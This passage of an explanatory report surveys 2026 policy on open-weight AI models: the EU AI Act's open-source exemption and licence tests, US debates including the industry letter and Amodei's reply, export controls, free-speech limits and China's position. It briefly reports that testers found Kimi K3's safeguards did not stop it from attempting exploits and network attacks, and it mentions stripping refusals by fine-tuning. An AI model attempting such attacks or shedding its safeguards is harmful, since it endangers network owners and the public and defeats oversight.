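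Testing alone doesn't prevent a model's release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in between and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits and attack networks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. There was no agreed threshold for withholding them, and Moonshot alone made the decision.

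## How have governments treated use restrictions on open weights?

No law required Moonshot to wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Governments have also left developers largely free to choose their licence terms. The European Union is the main exception, because it gives open-source models lighter duties, so it had to decide which licences count as open source. American officials have argued mostly about who may use Chinese models, regardless of the licence terms. China has so far let its developers publish their models' weights.

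### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning whoever develops such a model and puts it on the European market. The Act can cover models released as free downloads and models from outside the EU. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

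The EU AI Act exempts providers from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because public weights reveal little about that data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a free and open-source licence to let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission follows these guidelines when it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

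| Term or condition | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial or research use only | Disqualifies the licence |
| No redistribution of the model or its components | Disqualifies |
| An extra licence above a certain number of users | Disqualifies |
| A separate commercial licence for specific uses | Disqualifies |
| Credit for the author, or the same or comparable terms for later recipients | Allowed |
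| Identity checks before download | Allowed if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| Safety-oriented limits on particular uses | Allowed under conditions |

The licence must generally permit use for any purpose. But a developer may add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk, be based on objective criteria, and not unfairly target particular kinds of users.

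The Commission added this permission late. The draft that the European Commission (2025) put out for consultation in April let a provider restrict use only to secure credit and comparable distribution terms. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists the safety terms among the changes. The final guidelines still include the older rule that people must be able to use the model "without any restrictions" apart from those two. A court might find that rule hard to reconcile with the new permission.

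### How the best-known licences would fare

Llama 3.2's licence would not qualify for the exemption even if Meta deleted the whole Acceptable Use Policy, because of its 700-million-user threshold. Devstral 2's probably wouldn't qualify either, since the Commission treats a licence that is free for some but requires payment for use "over a certain scale" as a way of making money from the model, which also rules out the exemption. Kimi K2's licence is a closer case because its clause applies only to large businesses but requires them only to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow developers to require credit.

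OpenRAIL-M has a reasonable chance of passing the Commission's test. Its bans on exploiting minors and harassing people fit easily, and its flow-down clause resembles terms that the guidelines accept. Its ban on all medical advice hardly seems proportionate. The narrower clause allowing supervised advice, which McDuff and colleagues found in other licences, would be easier to defend.

GLM-5.3's security review has a safety purpose, but only very large hosts must pass it. To justify that threshold on safety grounds, Z.ai would have to explain why a host with $11 billion in revenue is more dangerous than one with $9 billion.

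European law may treat a model like BLOOM as open source even though its licence fails the Open Source Initiative's definition. This status brings developers little practical benefit. A developer whose licence fails the Commission's test may still release the model, but must write documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Few developers would rewrite a licence just to avoid these duties.

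### Why the most powerful models lose the exemption

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models that could affect the whole European market. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

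where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the threshold. If the developer trains the same model on 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the exemption disappears.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model distilled from a large one may be good at hacking yet fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than expected for its computing power.

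The Commission supports the exemption because open models help research and growth, and because public weights already provide some of the transparency that the documentation is for. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a law firm's guide to the rules, points out that being open source doesn't reduce the risks of such models. Their providers must notify the Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though for an open-weight model this protection makes sense only until release.

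Adding a use restriction doesn't restore the EU's open-source exemption for a model classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that safety measures may reduce a model's systemic risk but generally do not change its classification. The EU therefore tolerates safety clauses on ordinary models but requires further measures for the strongest ones.

The Act also reaches fewer people downstream than a flow-down clause does. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ana, who fine-tuned a model on customer-service chats in the earlier example, must pass on thirteen restrictions under OpenRAIL but has no provider's duties under the Act. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a hundred training examples and posts the result has no provider's duties either,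 though other laws may apply to what people then do with it.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

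That same summer, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in its Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper says the regulation sets a new timetable for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the rules on general-purpose models in place. The Commission plans to review its guidelines regularly, so it could widen or withdraw the permission for safety terms without new legislation.

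### American policy before July 2026

The debate in the United States began with whether the government should restrict open weights at all. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden called for a study, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. The NTIA looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. British and American government testers have since produced much of the evidence the NTIA lacked, at least on hacking.

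In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted every model with published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced closed models. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide and that the government later lifted the controls. The controls took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Similar controls could not have switched off GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

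At that month's G7 summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told President Trump and the heads of AI companies that an overnight shutdown would hurt the companies as well as their European customers. According to the same article, the episode pushed European businesses towards Chinese open-weight models, which they could run themselves. Price also attracted them, and the article mentions one company whose costs fell by about 95% after it moved from Claude to DeepSeek. But the directive also gave lawful users a reason to prefer models that no government can recall.

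### The July letter

Kimi K3's launch in July drew Washington's attention to Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios reporting, describes several options short of a ban. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to use their technology. Officials also considered limits on government purchasing and public warnings about security. The summary does not report a decision on any of these options.

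On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They compared open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet and argued that the United States should lead in both. They said that start-ups, universities and public bodies could build on a strong model without paying to train one, that competition would lower prices, and that customers would not depend on a single supplier.

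The letter's signatories also conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a prohibition. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. They also argued that closed models can fail or suffer break-ins, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warned against premature restrictions.

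The letter's concession doesn't support premise 1, because the signatories compared open models with closed ones, while premise 1 compares AI with other software. Open-source programs also leave their developers' control and are hard to recall. The concession gives some support to premise 2, since even companies that promote open release accept that it adds a risk. The letter doesn't mention licence terms, though some signatories, such as Black Forest Labs, write use restrictions themselves.

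Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for a danger that starts small, such as a new kind of fraud, but it would be a poor rule for a pandemic, because the harm would already be disastrous by the time it was demonstrated.

### Amodei's answer

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company missing from the list, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

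Amodei replied on Monday 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that public access to the weights is irrelevant to this threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

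His second fear is that models will be used in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may pose more of these risks than closed ones. But stopping American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and use restrictions in licences have the same weakness.

Amodei asked for three things instead:

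- Governments should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. This would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train powerful models at all, open or closed.
- They should act against the industrial-scale distillation of competitors' models.
- They should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whatever their country of origin and whether the weights are open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

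He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects an attacker to move faster than a country can produce and distribute a vaccine. He wants tests to settle such questions in advance.

Both sides had money at stake. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it gains when more people can run their own. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an open-weight developer that signed the letter, and the chip controls Amodei wants would reduce its sales. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies,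 though he denied that this was his aim. Limits on distillation and chips would also help Anthropic. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, yet both signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side.

Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than their dispute suggested. Neither wanted a ban, and both wanted targeted action against laboratories that unlawfully copy closed models. They disagreed about the burden of proof. Amodei would require developers of very capable models to test them before publishing the weights, while the signatories would wait for evidence of harm before restricting anything.

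### Since the summer

The American government had not restricted Chinese open-weight models by late November, but Zhou reports that Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for uses such as security research. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Pentagon, covering DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other named developers.

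The Senate draft's ban also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. OpenRAIL defines derivatives in much the same way, and the Pentagon, like a licensor, would have difficulty tracing a model's origins. A contractor who downloads a merged model with an incomplete history may not know that it derives partly from Qwen.

By November, officials were discussing a milder measure for private companies. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a plan to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. These would include Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. The plan was meant to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether it had much support. Two Republican committee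 chairmen investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI had already sent letters to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

These measures address dependence on China and the security of government systems, not the misuse that licence clauses forbid. None of them depends on what a user does with the model. Airbnb would have to disclose that it uses Qwen to answer questions about refunds, while a criminal using Qwen to write malware would presumably disclose nothing. The government has also had trouble following its own advice. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

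### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a seller to get permission before sending something abroad. American export rules generally exempt software and technical information that is already publicly available, as weights posted for free download are. Restricting exports also serves little purpose once people in other countries have the weights. The weights for Kimi and GLM come from China, so there is no American exporter to control.

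Plans for a 3D-printed gun offer a close parallel. In 2013 the State Department ordered the Texas group Defense Distributed to remove the files from its website, saying that posting them was an unlicensed export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and other sites kept copies online.

Chip controls act earlier, before there is a model to publish. In November the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The rules stop Chinese laboratories from renting computing power they are barred from buying. Such rules may slow development of the next model, but they can't affect weights already online. They also hold back harmless research along with dangerous work, since chips can be used for either.

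### Free speech and permission to publish

In the United States, a law that required developers to get permission before publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning official control over material before it is published.

The leading cases come from the dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California sided with him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, but added that the government may regulate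 what code does more readily than what it expresses. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because nobody reads them to learn an idea. They also lack a human author, which led Henderson and Lemley to doubt that copyright protects them and could weaken a developer's speech claim too. In the developer's favor, researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and language models mainly produce text.

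A licensing law would be easier to defend if it covered only models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, set clear standards and deadlines, and allowed a quick appeal. Amodei's proposal might meet these conditions, depending on what happens after a model fails a test. A duty to test models and report the results would be easier to defend than a power to forbid publication. Laws against harmful uses avoid most of the problem, since punishing fraud doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model.

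A private licence doesn't face this objection, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

### China

The Chinese government supports open models in public but hasn't promised to allow every release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that they overlooked the rest of the speech, in which Xi also asked for greater awareness of risk, for "security and controllability", and for better measures against losing control of AI.

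The phrase "open source and openness" appeared in China's national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing is embracing open models but has not decided how to balance those aims.

He is confident that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so the government evidently found the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to its start-ups, and undercutting expensive American models. They also suit companies that can't get enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

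Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms people would need to organise on. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end it. That possibility has become more serious since he wrote in August, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on a British hacking test.

Chinese officials have been firmer about foreign restrictions. In response to the American disclosure plan, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes politicising trade and technology and will protect the lawful rights of its businesses. The article on 虎嗅网 suggests that Chinese developers who commit to EU rules in order to sell there could also run into their own government's limits on sending advanced weights abroad.

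### What a law can do that a licence cannot

The AI Act forbids some uses of AI regardless of a model's licence. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and predicting crimes solely by profiling people. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

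If an OpenRAIL licence forbids an employer in Lyon from using a model to monitor its staff's moods, the employer can switch to an Apache 2.0 model. But the EU AI Act applies to both models, so switching doesn't avoid the Act's restrictions on such monitoring.

| | Use restriction in a licence | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | People who accepted the terms, and perhaps later recipients | Everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed |
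| Where it applies | In principle worldwide, but only through local courts | Mainly in one territory or market |
| Penalty | Loss of permission, or damages that are hard to prove | Fines, exclusion from the market, or prison for some crimes |
| Who enforces it | The developer, if it chooses to | Regulators, police and prosecutors |
| Who writes it | The developer | Legislators and officials, subject to review by courts |

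Governments can enforce their laws only where they have power. The EU can fine a company that sells in Europe, but neither it nor Meta can make the Chinese army stop using Llama. A developer may even escape some duties by clearly excluding distribution in the EU, because under the EU's guidelines, a business that builds the model into a European product may then count as the provider instead.

Law also gives people more ways to object to a rule than a company's license does. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, Parliament and the member states adopted it, and the final text appeared eight months later. Meta can change its list of forbidden uses much faster, though its users can choose another model.

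Government orders can be just as abrupt. The June directive cut European customers off from Fable 5 without a vote by their elected representatives, and no other licence from Anthropic would have exempted them.
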